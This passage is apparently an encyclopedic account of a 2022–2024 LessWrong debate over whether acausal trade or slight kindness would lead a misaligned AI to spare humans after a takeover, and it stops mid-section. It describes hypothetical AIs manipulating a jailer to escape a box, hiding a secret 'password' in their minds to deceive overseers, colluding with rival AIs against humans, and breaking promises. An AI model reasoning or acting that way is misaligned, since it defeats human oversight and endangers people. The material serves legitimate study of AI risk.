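# The 2022–2024 debate over whether acausal trade would make a misaligned AI spare humanity

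## The question and the ideas it rests on

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do in return. Between 2022 and 2024, a small group of AI safety researchers, writing mostly on the web forum LessWrong, debated whether such trade would protect humans from a misaligned AI, meaning one that has goals its makers did not want and is able to take control of the world. Their stock example was the paperclip maximizer, an AI that values only the quantity of some object worthless to humans. After a takeover, when such an AI has gained lasting control, humans would have nothing left to bargain with. The dispute is about whether a bargain with other parties, whom the AI never meets, could give it a reason to leave humans alive.

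One planet is a trivial share of the reachable universe, which is the matter that a civilization starting from Earth could obtain before meeting aliens or the cosmic horizon. Still, a paperclip maximizer has a use for every planet, and it gains nothing by leaving one alone unless it gets something in return. So the argument is about who would give the AI something for sparing humanity, and how the AI could come to count on receiving it. Following it takes some decision theory, a little quantum mechanics and a philosophical argument about simulated worlds.

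### Two theories of choice

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor named Omega puts two boxes in front of a player. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if Omega expected the player to take both. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should weigh only what its act physically causes. Taking the second box cannot change what is in the first, so a CDT agent takes both and ends up $1,000 better off than if it had left the second box, whatever Omega did earlier. If Omega predicts well, such agents mostly get only $1,000. Logical decision theory (LDT) is Nate Soares's name for a family of theories, including functional and updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts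 that procedure. Omega's prediction is one of those places, so an LDT agent treats the contents of the first box as depending on its choice and takes only that box.

Omega need not be a very good predictor for this. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, puts the threshold at 50.05%, for a player who values every dollar equally. The figure follows from comparing two averages. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts correctly. Taking one box yields p × $1,000,000. Taking both yields (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since the million is there only when Omega has made a mistake. One box is better when

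p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to 2p > 1.001, or p > 0.5005. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the averages are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two.

The forecast only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss, but it has to depend on the choice. Soares illustrates this with a second character, Omicron, who fills the boxes without regard to what the player will do. An LDT agent facing Omicron takes both boxes. According to Soares, people who think of LDT as the theory that recommends taking one box have mistaken its result in one setting for a preference.

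Academic philosophers have been skeptical of LDT. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he recommended against publishing a paper on it by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the form he refereed. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent, so the player can see the million. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000, because if it recommended taking both, Omega would probably have foreseen that and the million would not be there. Schwarz finds this advice insane, though he admits that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises. He also makes a more technical objection, that the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, but includes no account of what would follow from that impossibility. Soares in effect concedes this, since he reserves the name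 LDT for the finished theory and lists an account of "logical counterfactuals" among the parts still missing. His claim about AI does not depend on the finished theory, because he is asking what an agent of this general kind would do to humans, not whether it would be right to reason that way.

### Whom an LDT agent cooperates with

The prisoner's dilemma adds a second player who also chooses. In the version Schwarz gives, the police hold a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. They play only once, and neither cares what happens to the other.

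Confessing shortens the woman's sentence whatever the clone does, from one year to nothing if the clone stays silent and from ten years to five if the clone confesses. If both follow CDT, both confess and serve five years. If both follow LDT, each reasons that the other is using the same decision procedure, so they will either both stay silent or both confess. They stay silent and serve one year because that is the better of the two outcomes.

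A paperclip maximizer that follows LDT would cooperate with another LDT agent because that gets it more paperclips. Soares wrote his post to correct the view that such cooperation is kindness among agents of the same sort, after seeing a tweet in which Will Eden suggested that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. His counterexample is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever its opponent does, so the paperclip maximizer would defect against it, again to get more paperclips.

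LDT can, however, recommend cooperating with rocks if the other opponents are agents who cooperate only with players that would also cooperate with a rock. In Soares's example, 10% of opponents are rocks and 90% are such agents, and LDT recommends cooperating with all of them. Under Schwarz's prison sentences, a player who spares rocks serves one year in every game. A player who exploits them serves nothing against a rock but five years against everybody else, which averages 4.5 years in Soares's example. Sparing rocks gives a shorter average sentence whenever the agents who object to exploitation make up more than a fifth of the opponents. How an LDT agent treats a helpless party can thus depend on who else it expects to deal with and how much they have to offer.

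### Trade without contact

Acausal trade extends the clones' reasoning to parties who are not copies of each other and want different things. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a playful essay dated 1 April, describes two players who each have a perfect model of the other's brain. Each can bargain with the model, see what the other will do and act accordingly. They exchange no messages and don't need to trust each other. The trade is called "acausal" because nothing one player does physically affects the other.

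In an acausal trade, each party must care about something that happens where the other is. Each must predict the other well enough to tell a cheat from an honest partner, and must make its own conduct depend on that prediction, or it can't take part in the trade. Both must also gain, usually because each gives up something the other values more. Here, the misaligned AI holds the Earth and the people on it. Its partner would be a civilization elsewhere that wants those people to live and controls matter it could turn into paperclips for the AI, though neither would ever see the other deliver.

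Such a partner might be found in a different course of our own history. In the physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, and the world divides into diverging histories called branches. Each branch has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the branch's weight, or measure. A quantum coin with amplitudes of 0.6 for heads and 0.8 for tails leaves 36% of the measure in branches where it shows heads and 64% in branches where it shows tails. Measures multiply along a history, so a branch that depends on ten independent even-odds events each going a particular way has 1/1,024 of the measure it started from. The debaters are interested in surviving branches, those in which humans build an aligned AI and keep control of their future. People in a surviving branch might wish to help people in the others, but they could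 not send them anything, including a signal.

Measure differs from credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi should have a credence of one half that it is even. But the digit is the same in every branch, so the measure of branches where it is even is either zero or one. Similarly, a person may give humanity a fair chance of survival while suspecting that the outcome is already settled and is the same in nearly all the branches that lead on from today.

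### Simulated worlds

The second route to a bargain relies on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world we observe is a computation run by somebody in base reality, the physical world that contains the computers. *Are you in a computer simulation?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), assumes that conscious experience depends on the structure of a computation and not on the material that carries it out. If so, a technologically mature civilization could run astronomical numbers of simulations of its ancestors with a small fraction of its resources. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before reaching technological maturity, mature civilizations have next to no interest in simulating their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

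People inside a simulation might have no way to tell. Bostrom's paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* points out that simulators could leave most microscopic detail blank and fill it in whenever somebody looked through an electron microscope. Computers are harder to fake because their users can check the results, so a simulation might have to model them down to individual logic elements. That would still take little computing power by the standards of a mature civilization. Bostrom was writing about human observers, however, and participants in the later debate disagree about whether a superintelligence would be as easy to fool.

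An agent's uncertainty about which world it is in can change what it should rationally do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes two AI agents who play a single prisoner's dilemma after a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, but at each level the device has perhaps a 1% chance of failing to run, so the nesting eventually ends. An agent in this position cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, the real opponent may cooperate after seeing it cooperate, which gives it a reason to cooperate even though the game happens only once.

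This reasoning requires less of the agent than acausal trade does. A simulated AI's behavior physically causes how its simulators respond, so even a CDT agent has reason to behave well if it thinks there is a high enough chance that someone is watching and will reward it.

### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had discussed a human version of this idea before anyone applied it to AI. In a 2004 paper, Adam Elga imagined a Dr. Evil who learns that an exact duplicate of him exists and will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, since he cannot be sure he is not the duplicate, but said that he was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

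Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the AI version to a message that Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list on the prospect of superhuman AI. In Nelson's puzzle, people will build either a friendly AI or a rogue one in 2040, and nothing anyone does can change the odds between the two. The rogue AI would convert the whole Earth into computing hardware to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson asked what a person in 2007 could still do to deter it.

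Nelson answered with a public promise that, if the friendly AI comes about, he will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and run the copy until it must decide what to do about humanity. The friendly AI would switch the copy off before it could finish C if it attacked, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly and computed C by harmless means. The real rogue AI of 2040 would have read the whole internet, so it would know of the promise, and it could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. In a second proposal, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one. He claimed a low but not negligible probability of success.

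The result depends heavily on the AI's goal. Suppose the AI puts its chance of completing C at b if it converts the Earth and at g if it leaves the Earth alone, and its credence in being the copy is s. An attack succeeds only if the AI is the original, so its chance of success is b × (1 − s). Restraint gives it a chance of roughly g in either case, and is the better choice when s is greater than 1 − g/b. Calculating 400 places takes far less than a planet's resources, so g and b are close together. If b is 99.9% and g is 99%, for example, a credence of about 0.9% in being the copy is enough. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is harder to satisfy, and it may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips at all. The promise also has no effect on an AI that destroys the world before it considers the simulation hypothesis.

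Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a short version of the idea, called "anthropic capture". According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Bostrom lists this among methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining it and setting tripwires. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) notes that he had in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals, much like the one in Nelson's puzzle. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who suspect they are in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today, try to be entertaining and care less about others. On that view, suspicion alone would not lead an AI to spare humans. The AI would also need some reason to think that its simulators want humans spared, which Nelson's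 promise was meant to supply in advance.

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), Bostrom looked for second-best ways to give an AI acceptable values, in case the best ways proved too hard to implement. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford presented the draft as a last resort in which the creative use of acausal trade might improve the odds of an acceptable outcome. Nelson's proposal also had successors. *Message to Any Future AI*, written for an AI to find and read, gives "Rolf Nelson's attack" as one of its reasons for telling the AI that somebody may be testing its benevolence.

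Most participants in the exchange that began in 2022 knew this history. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded, and both argued that decision theory gives the AI no reason to spare us. The main replies came from Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research; and David Matolcsi, who proposed that surviving humans could compensate the AI through simulations.

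| Date | Who | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Soares | Whether LDT gives a misaligned AI a reason to leave humans anything |
| 2023 | Christiano, Soares and others | Comment threads on whether an AI that took over would kill everyone |
| September 2024 | Yudkowsky | Whether superintelligences would leave Earth a little sunlight |
| September 2024 | Matolcsi | Payment for humanity's survival through simulations |
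| Later | Soares | A concession on part of the dispute |

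## Soares and Yudkowsky: decision theory gives the AI no reason to spare us

Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* with editing help from Yudkowsky, who contributed a few paragraphs. Both accept that an LDT agent would keep a bargain with humans if keeping it got the agent more of what it wanted, but they deny that humans can offer such a bargain. They argue that if people accidentally build a paperclip maximizer, it will turn them into paperclips because doing so gets it more paperclips.

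Much of the post is a dialogue with an imaginary objector who keeps proposing ways humans might have something to trade. Soares often grants the proposal for the sake of argument, then looks for the next problem.

### The AI in the box

Suppose a paperclip maximizer runs on a computer sealed off from the world, and only one person can release it. It can't make any paperclips unless she does. Once released, it could keep half the reachable universe and use the other half for what humans want, so both sides seem to gain.

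Soares replies that the AI "hacks through you like butter", meaning that a superintelligence would manipulate its jailer into opening the box. He also doubts that one person would ever decide whether to release it. He thinks a bureaucracy is more likely to decide, and that it would release the AI because a competitor was close behind. But he sets both points aside and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the jailer can't be manipulated and really does make the decision.

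She still has to decide whether this AI would give up part of the universe. Soares imagines her looking at code she does not fully understand and guessing that there is a 50% chance the AI will hand over half. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, more than she can hope for from the next lab's AI, so she opens the box.

Soares thinks this reasoning gets everyone killed. Once the AI has gathered all the matter it can reach, it must choose between giving up half and keeping everything. Its choice depends on whether the person who let it out would have acted differently if it were going to betray her. She would not have, because she was guessing and would have made the same guess about any AI that looked the same to her. An AI that betrays her therefore gets out of the box just as easily as one that shares, and ends up with twice as many paperclips.

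A short calculation shows how much the AI would have to believe about her. Let s be the share of the universe it has promised, and c its credence that her decision depended on whether it would pay. Assume that if her decision did depend on this, she would never have released a traitor. An AI that pays keeps 1 − s in either case. An AI that betrays her gets everything if her decision did not depend on its choice and nothing if it did, which averages 1 − c. Paying is better when

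1 − s > 1 − c, or c > s.

The AI would therefore hand over half the universe only if it thought the jailer was more likely than not to be able to tell what it was going to do. If she is only guessing, she is in Omicron's position, and an LDT agent takes the whole universe for the same reason that it takes both of Omicron's boxes.

### Looking honest and being honest

An AI that would reward its jailer for releasing it has a strong incentive to show her that it would, since otherwise she may leave it in the box. But Soares argues that it has an even stronger incentive to appear willing to reward her while planning not to. If nobody understands the numerical weights that make up its mind, a deceptive AI could give every argument for its honesty that an honest one could.

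Soares illustrates the problem with a password, "potato". Suppose the AI has some control over its own mind and adds a few obscure parts to it. Its human jailer understands most of the mind and finds some leftover complexity, as she would expect. An alien superintelligence can see that the AI cooperates only with parties who can read its mind well enough to find the password. The AI can then betray the humans and still trade with the aliens.

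The objector wonders whether aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that treats weaker parties this way, which is the case of the cooperating rocks again. Soares accepts that enough objecting aliens could change the AI's behavior, but says the AI would weigh them by how many paperclips they could offer, not by their number. He doubts that many aliens would object, or that trading with them would be worth half of our reachable universe.

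Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, a short reply to Soares, doubted that humans would be so easy to fool. Noosphere89 hoped for progress on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. A full solution might not be necessary, because truthful answers from one particular system could let people base their decision to release it on what it was going to do. Noosphere89 also thought humans would have time to check, putting the chance that the first human-level AI rapidly improves itself beyond our understanding at only 2–3%. Truthful answers would help a good deal with an AI that is lying about its present intentions, but less with the problem Soares describes, because the mind that chooses whether to keep its side of the bargain does not exist yet when the jailer makes her decision. Her AI might sincerely expect to keep the bargain and be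 wrong about what it will become.

Noosphere89 also argued that an infinite multiverse contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so a bargain between them should split everything evenly. A commenter, interstice, objected that having infinitely many on both sides doesn't imply an even split, because a suitable measure could give the two sides very different amounts of bargaining power.

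### Rival AIs

Even if the jailer can read the AI's mind, the AI has no reason to make a fair offer unless she can tell what share of the universe it is offering and vary her decision accordingly. Soares also notes that if other labs are using similar designs and are not far behind, the next misaligned AI can underbid her.

One commenter on the post gave an example in which an AI trades with another AI instead of with humans. AI A wants paperclips. AI B wants staples, and another lab will soon release it without any precautions. The humans tell A that they will let it out only if it gives them half the universe. A instead makes an acausal deal with B. A refuses to make itself legible, so the humans leave it in its box, and B takes over and fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. Both AIs do better than if A had accepted the humans' offer, which would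 have left A with half the universe and B with nothing.

The humans cannot avoid this by asking for less. Whatever share they demand, A and B can split it and both gain. The humans have no part in the deal because they have no control over what B does.

### Saying what humans want

A binding promise also does little good if it commits the AI to building the wrong thing. Soares simplifies the example by supposing that humans want only diamonds. The jailer explains that a diamond is four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI answers that she has left a great many details open and that it doesn't think in anything like English. She could ask it to make her smarter and then consult her again, but it would need to know which ways of making her smarter are consistent with her values, and she can't specify those any better than she can specify a diamond.

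Training the AI on human judgments does not obviously solve the problem. Suppose its trainers label many examples as good or bad. They will label some bad things "good" by mistake because those things look good. When the AI later works out which concept best fits the labels, "what these people would call good" will fit better than "good". Soares thinks this happens by default, though he believes someone who understood the AI's mind deeply enough could find a way to point it at the right concept.

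A commenter found this argument confusing because a superintelligence would know what its trainers had intended, probably better than they did. Someone in the thread explained that Soares was asking what the training data pointed to, not what the trainers had meant. An AI can know what people meant and still have goals or bargains that refer to something else.

The commenter with the staple example had a better objection. If the jailer is immune to manipulation and the AI can make itself understood, the AI could teach her what she needs to know to state her terms and check them. Specifying what humans want would then not be an additional obstacle. This seems right, but it depends heavily on her being immune to manipulation, since she would be learning the theory of her own values from the party she is bargaining with.

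### Devils and angels

Soares argues that anyone who could make this bargain successfully would not need to, because they would already have done two difficult things. They would have specified what they want precisely enough for a superintelligence to build it, which he calls solving the outer alignment problem in its entirety. They would also have looked into a mind and established what it will do once it is far more intelligent than they are.

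The humans could instead build a superintelligence with whatever goals it ended up with and store it on a disk, unable to act, unless it wrote the code for a second AI. They would have to be able to verify that the second AI would spend only 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and devote the rest to humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If the first AI refused, they could store it and try another.

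Soares argues that if the humans cannot verify that the second AI would do good things unconditionally, they certainly cannot verify the more complicated property that it would do good things because of a bargain. He writes that people who can deal with devils "can simply summon angels instead".

The commenter who had worked out the staple example thought the humans would not get such favorable terms, because all the misaligned AIs they might create could adopt a policy of refusing bad offers. Suppose an AI has probability p of being the one the humans build. If all the possible AIs would accept 0.1% of the universe, this one can expect p × 0.1%. If they all hold out for half and divide it among their goals in proportion to their probabilities, it can expect p × 50%, 500 times as much. The humans could reject that offer too, but they would be refusing an even split, which might be too risky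 with a rival lab close behind.

This weakens the example more than the argument. Whether the agreed share is 0.1% or 50%, the humans still have to verify what the second AI will do, and Soares says they could use that ability to build an aligned AI. He is unsure whether people could understand an alien mind well enough to trade with it without already understanding minds well enough to build an aligned one, but he thinks they probably could not.

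He also warns against treating his obstacles as a complete list to work through. He thinks the real failure would probably come earlier and be more embarrassing. Humanity would launch a paperclip maximizer because it could not stop itself, and the AI would never have had any incentive to trade.

### "We only need a star system"

The objector can ask for much less than half the universe. A single star system would be enough for humans to live in, and the AI would lose very little by giving it up. In the calculation above, the AI gives up what is asked when c is greater than s, so a smaller request lowers the credence it needs. The AI would refuse even one star system only if it were almost completely certain that the humans' decision to release it did not depend on what it would do.

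Soares answers that a superintelligence could be that certain. It would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence that the humans' choice did not depend on its own. One toss's worth of evidence halves the odds of something, so 75 tosses' worth reduces even odds to about one chance in 38 sextillion (3.8 × 10²²). People acquire this much evidence all the time. For example, a person who correctly recites a 23-digit number has given slightly more than 75 tosses' worth of evidence that they are not making it up. The AI in Soares's story can examine the whole history of its release for as long as it likes.

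Soares's answer is convincing about the jailer, since a superintelligence could presumably find out whether she was guessing. But the AI must also be sure that it has the right account of what it means for one decision to depend on another, and this is the part of LDT that Soares himself lists as unfinished. Studying the jailer more closely would not reveal a mistake in that account.

One commenter suggested that AIs might differ on this point. One AI might see itself as logically correlated with anything that even remotely attempts LDT-style reasoning, and another only with near-perfect copies of its own code. The commenter tentatively thought that both views could be stable on reflection, like a choice of prior probabilities. An AI of the first kind might never get c down to one in 10²². But the commenter did not expect this to save anybody, because if humans do not understand the correlation,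 they cannot use it to steer the AI toward being nice, and the effect is like shuffling a deck of cards that is already in random order.

### What survives if the assumptions hold

The commenter who suggested that rival AIs could outbid the jailer also noted a limit to this. B can offer A only what B will control. If B starts six months later than A would have, it reaches every distant place six months later and cannot compensate A for what A could have done there in the meantime. If the humans ask for no more than what A would lose from the delay, A does better by dealing with them.

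The difference is small as a proportion but large by human standards. If two spheres expand at the speed of light and the second starts half a year later, its radius stays half a light-year shorter. When the first has a radius of ten billion light-years, the difference is about one part in seven billion of its volume, ignoring the expansion of space. The commenter guessed that humans could plausibly bargain for "a solid galaxy or ten" for the next trillion years. With no rival lab, they might get far more, since the other bidders would be distant aliens who could use our part of space only after reaching it.

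This result depends on perfect boxes, humans who can't be hacked, and being able to understand the AI's mind fully if it tries to be understood. The commenter called the obstacles to those assumptions massive. Soares had already said that trading with a misaligned AI did not look literally impossible, so the two disagree less than it might seem. They differ over what would happen in a hypothetical situation that neither expects to occur.

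Participants in the thread also discussed how strong the assumptions about decision theory must be for a trade to work. One said that if decision theory did lead to nice things, the most plausible route was an extreme version of updateless decision theory, though they added that this could be crazy. An agent following it would reason as if it did not yet know which agent it was or what it valued, and so might give some weight to everyone's interests. Someone replied that other kinds of acausal trade need much weaker assumptions. Two parties might trade by simulating each other. An agent might also cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. This second kind, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, arguably requires only a theory on which two clones in a prisoner's dilemma should stay silent, and many theories besides LDT meet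 that condition.

So showing that LDT gives humans no leverage would not rule out acausal trade in general. Still, neither alternative obviously helps the jailer. She cannot simulate a superintelligent AI, and the AI has little reason to think her guess came from reasoning like its own.

### Who encouraged the hope

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the view Soares was trying to correct. Their exchange in the comments on Soares's post returned to an article Dai had written about fifteen years earlier, which argued that being smart can be a disadvantage. In the article, people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and only some of the outcomes become public. Some smart players can predict which rounds will stay private. Everyone else expects them to defect in those rounds, so they can end up worse off than players who can't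 make such predictions.

Yudkowsky had replied at the time that truly smart players would foresee this and make cooperation the smart thing to do, even in private. Dai took that to imply that a human could cooperate with an LDT agent in a game they play only once. For AI, this seemed to mean that if nobody can solve alignment, humanity should "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, which should then "cooperate" by treating people well.

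Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to each other. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". He had used "dumb player" to mean one who could not predict which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully. He said he had not realized the discussion was about humans at all, and he apologized for the possible misunderstanding. Dai was not persuaded, pointing out that the article mentioned humans in its first paragraph and that one of Yudkowsky's comments had been about a game between a smart player and Dai himself.

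Another participant said that the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma fails because humanity cannot make its decision to build an AI depend on how that AI would behave. Dai answered that the standard prisoner's dilemma does not let players condition on each other's strategies either, and that Yudkowsky's innovation was to suggest they could do so by simulation or logical inference. He remembered Yudkowsky as too optimistic about how well people could make such predictions. By then they were arguing about what Yudkowsky used to believe, which Dai called a historical footnote. None of them claimed that a misaligned AI would repay people who built it without understanding it.

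### The 2025 version: promises

In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, along with extensive online material. One of the essays, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, returns to the boxed AI with much less decision theory. It asks whether people could make a deal with a young AI they can still shut down, letting it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to devote a significant fraction of the universe to a future they would consider wonderful.

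The AI might keep the promise out of something like honor. People often keep their word even when the other side can do nothing more for them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this is because a good reputation brings benefits in the distant future, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct that applies only when reputation is at stake. They see no reason to expect that training an AI would produce the same distaste. Even among humans, honor often fails when one side becomes much more powerful, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them.

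The remaining possible motive is self-interest. In Soares and Yudkowsky's example, a lab has developed AI #1, and a reckless developer is two months away from AI #2, which would wipe out both humanity and AI #1. The lab and its AI both have strong reason to make a deal, and the AI may even be capable of making a binding commitment. But the lab cannot tell whether the AI has made one. The AI may be lying, or it may be mistaken about what it will want as a superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this, with some caution, to a promise made at age four, which most adults do not feel obliged to keep.

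Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate the general problem with the example of buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart might decide to buy if more than 80% of the cars on the market work. But if the salesman can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one, so the market average is irrelevant. The jailer in the 2022 post makes the same mistake when she assumes a 50% chance that her AI will pay. They think AI #1 would probably resemble a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

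In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published results on programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", which it defects against. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that two superintelligences could have good reason to trust each other. Humans could not join in, because they cannot read an AI's code and work out what the superintelligence it becomes will do.

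They therefore advise people against making any such deals. They also think it wrong to break a promise to an AI, and they object to the practice, common around 2024, of promising ChatGPT money to get more thorough answers.

The 2025 essay ends with the claim that a superintelligence will not give up resources, "even in small quantities", to keep a promise to humans when it can simply lie. In 2022, Soares had treated small requests as a separate case and answered it with the 75 coin tosses. The essay extends the conclusion to small quantities without repeating that step. Its claim also concerns only promises made to humans, so it does not cover an AI that spares them because someone else gives it something in return.

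## Christiano and Greenblatt: a tiny share is cheap enough to expect

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt think a misaligned AI may well use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. The AI might care slightly about those humans and spare them without getting anything in exchange. Or somebody else might care about them and offer the AI something in return for sparing them, which even a completely indifferent paperclip maximizer could accept.

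Let s be the share of its resources the AI loses by sparing humans. Let k be the share it would give up out of kindness, and p the share it expects to receive as payment. The AI spares humans when

k + p > s.

Much of the disagreement arises because Soares and Yudkowsky write about an AI for which k and p are both zero, while their critics question whether anyone could be sure of that when s is so small.

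### The price of leaving humans alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. It would burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, whatever it hadn't burned would freeze. It would also be safer for the AI to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence, because they might build another.

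Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should say how much the AI would gain. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, nearly all of it from not having to slow its industry to keep Earth habitable. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison. On rival superintelligences, he thought even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious trouble from humans very unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full", added that several superintelligent police officers per human would not take many resources compared with keeping the humans themselves alive.

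A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences are at all similar, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the resources at stake. He thought the outcome depended on whether the AI would have such a preference, and that Soares had skipped that question.

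Soares agreed that he had not thought about it much. He said the post was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and he added a note at the top to make this clearer. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he did not count as survival. He also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Christiano had offered evidential cooperation in large worlds as another reason for an AI to care a tiny bit, but Soares said it had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

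Shulman still objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so Soares ought to have good grounds for telling them they will die. He added that an AI could be indifferent to humans and still have practical reasons to keep them alive, such as trade or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond. Soares answered that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, and that he could do the same without mentioning every exotic way a person might be restored.

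### Slight kindness

Christiano made his main argument for kindness in comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Raymond Arnold reprinted much of the exchange in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). Christiano defined kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want for themselves, and he measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend helping them get it. People kill cows for a significant gain, but he thought they would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. He put humanity's kindness at well over a millionth.

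Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. That would make it at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. One species is a small sample, but Christiano thought the theoretical arguments on the other side were even weaker. Such faint kindness uses almost none of an agent's resources, so evolution and training put little pressure on it to disappear. An AI with more jumbled preferences is also more likely to have a kind one among them.

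Yudkowsky had argued that human kindness depended on many accidents. People needed to trade favors, for example, and they used empathy to model each other. Christiano counted about ten of these and thought the long list supported his own view. If any one of ten independent causes were enough to produce kindness, and each arose in half of all species, only one species in 1,024 would have no kindness at all, compared with half if there were only one such cause. An AI might have none of the human causes, but Christiano said it would have others, such as learning to imitate people who are kind.

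Christiano did find one argument for the opposite view compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept optimizing them as they got smarter. Machine learning does keep optimizing a system as it gets smarter. But he thought this would remove kindness only if being kind were a disadvantage in training.

Soares accepted that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted it would choose that way. It might, for instance, grant everybody's wishes, which only the most careful people would survive. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understand friendship. This objection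 is serious because it applies however few resources it would take to give humans what they want. An AI may still prefer to use those resources on something similar that it likes better.

Christiano replied that most people who want to help some creatures will change their plan if they learn the creatures hate it. Respecting someone's preferences often means letting them run their own affairs, which does not require working out what they would want on ideal reflection. Soares was imagining something more gradual, in which the creatures agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this.

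Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested that the simplest form of this kindness is strict nonintervention. The AI would give humanity a fixed amount of computing power and let it run as a closed world. This would avoid most of the problem Soares raised, since the AI would not have to interpret anyone's wishes. Nesov noted, however, that people could still ruin such a world themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the preference would survive reflection, and compared it with how modern people regard their ancestors' gods. Somebody from an earlier age might think it harsh to do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow, but people today don't feel harsh, because they no longer believe in such spirits. Habryka expected notions like "agent", "weak" and "preference" to look just as confused to a superintelligence. Greenblatt took him to be saying that humans too,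 if they thought for long enough, would let humanity die out to use the resources for something else, and found that implausible, at least where the people concerned want to go on living. Habryka's comparison is also clearly weak in one respect, since people stopped caring for the gods largely because they concluded that the gods did not exist, and an AI will not discover that about humans.

### Payment from somebody who does care

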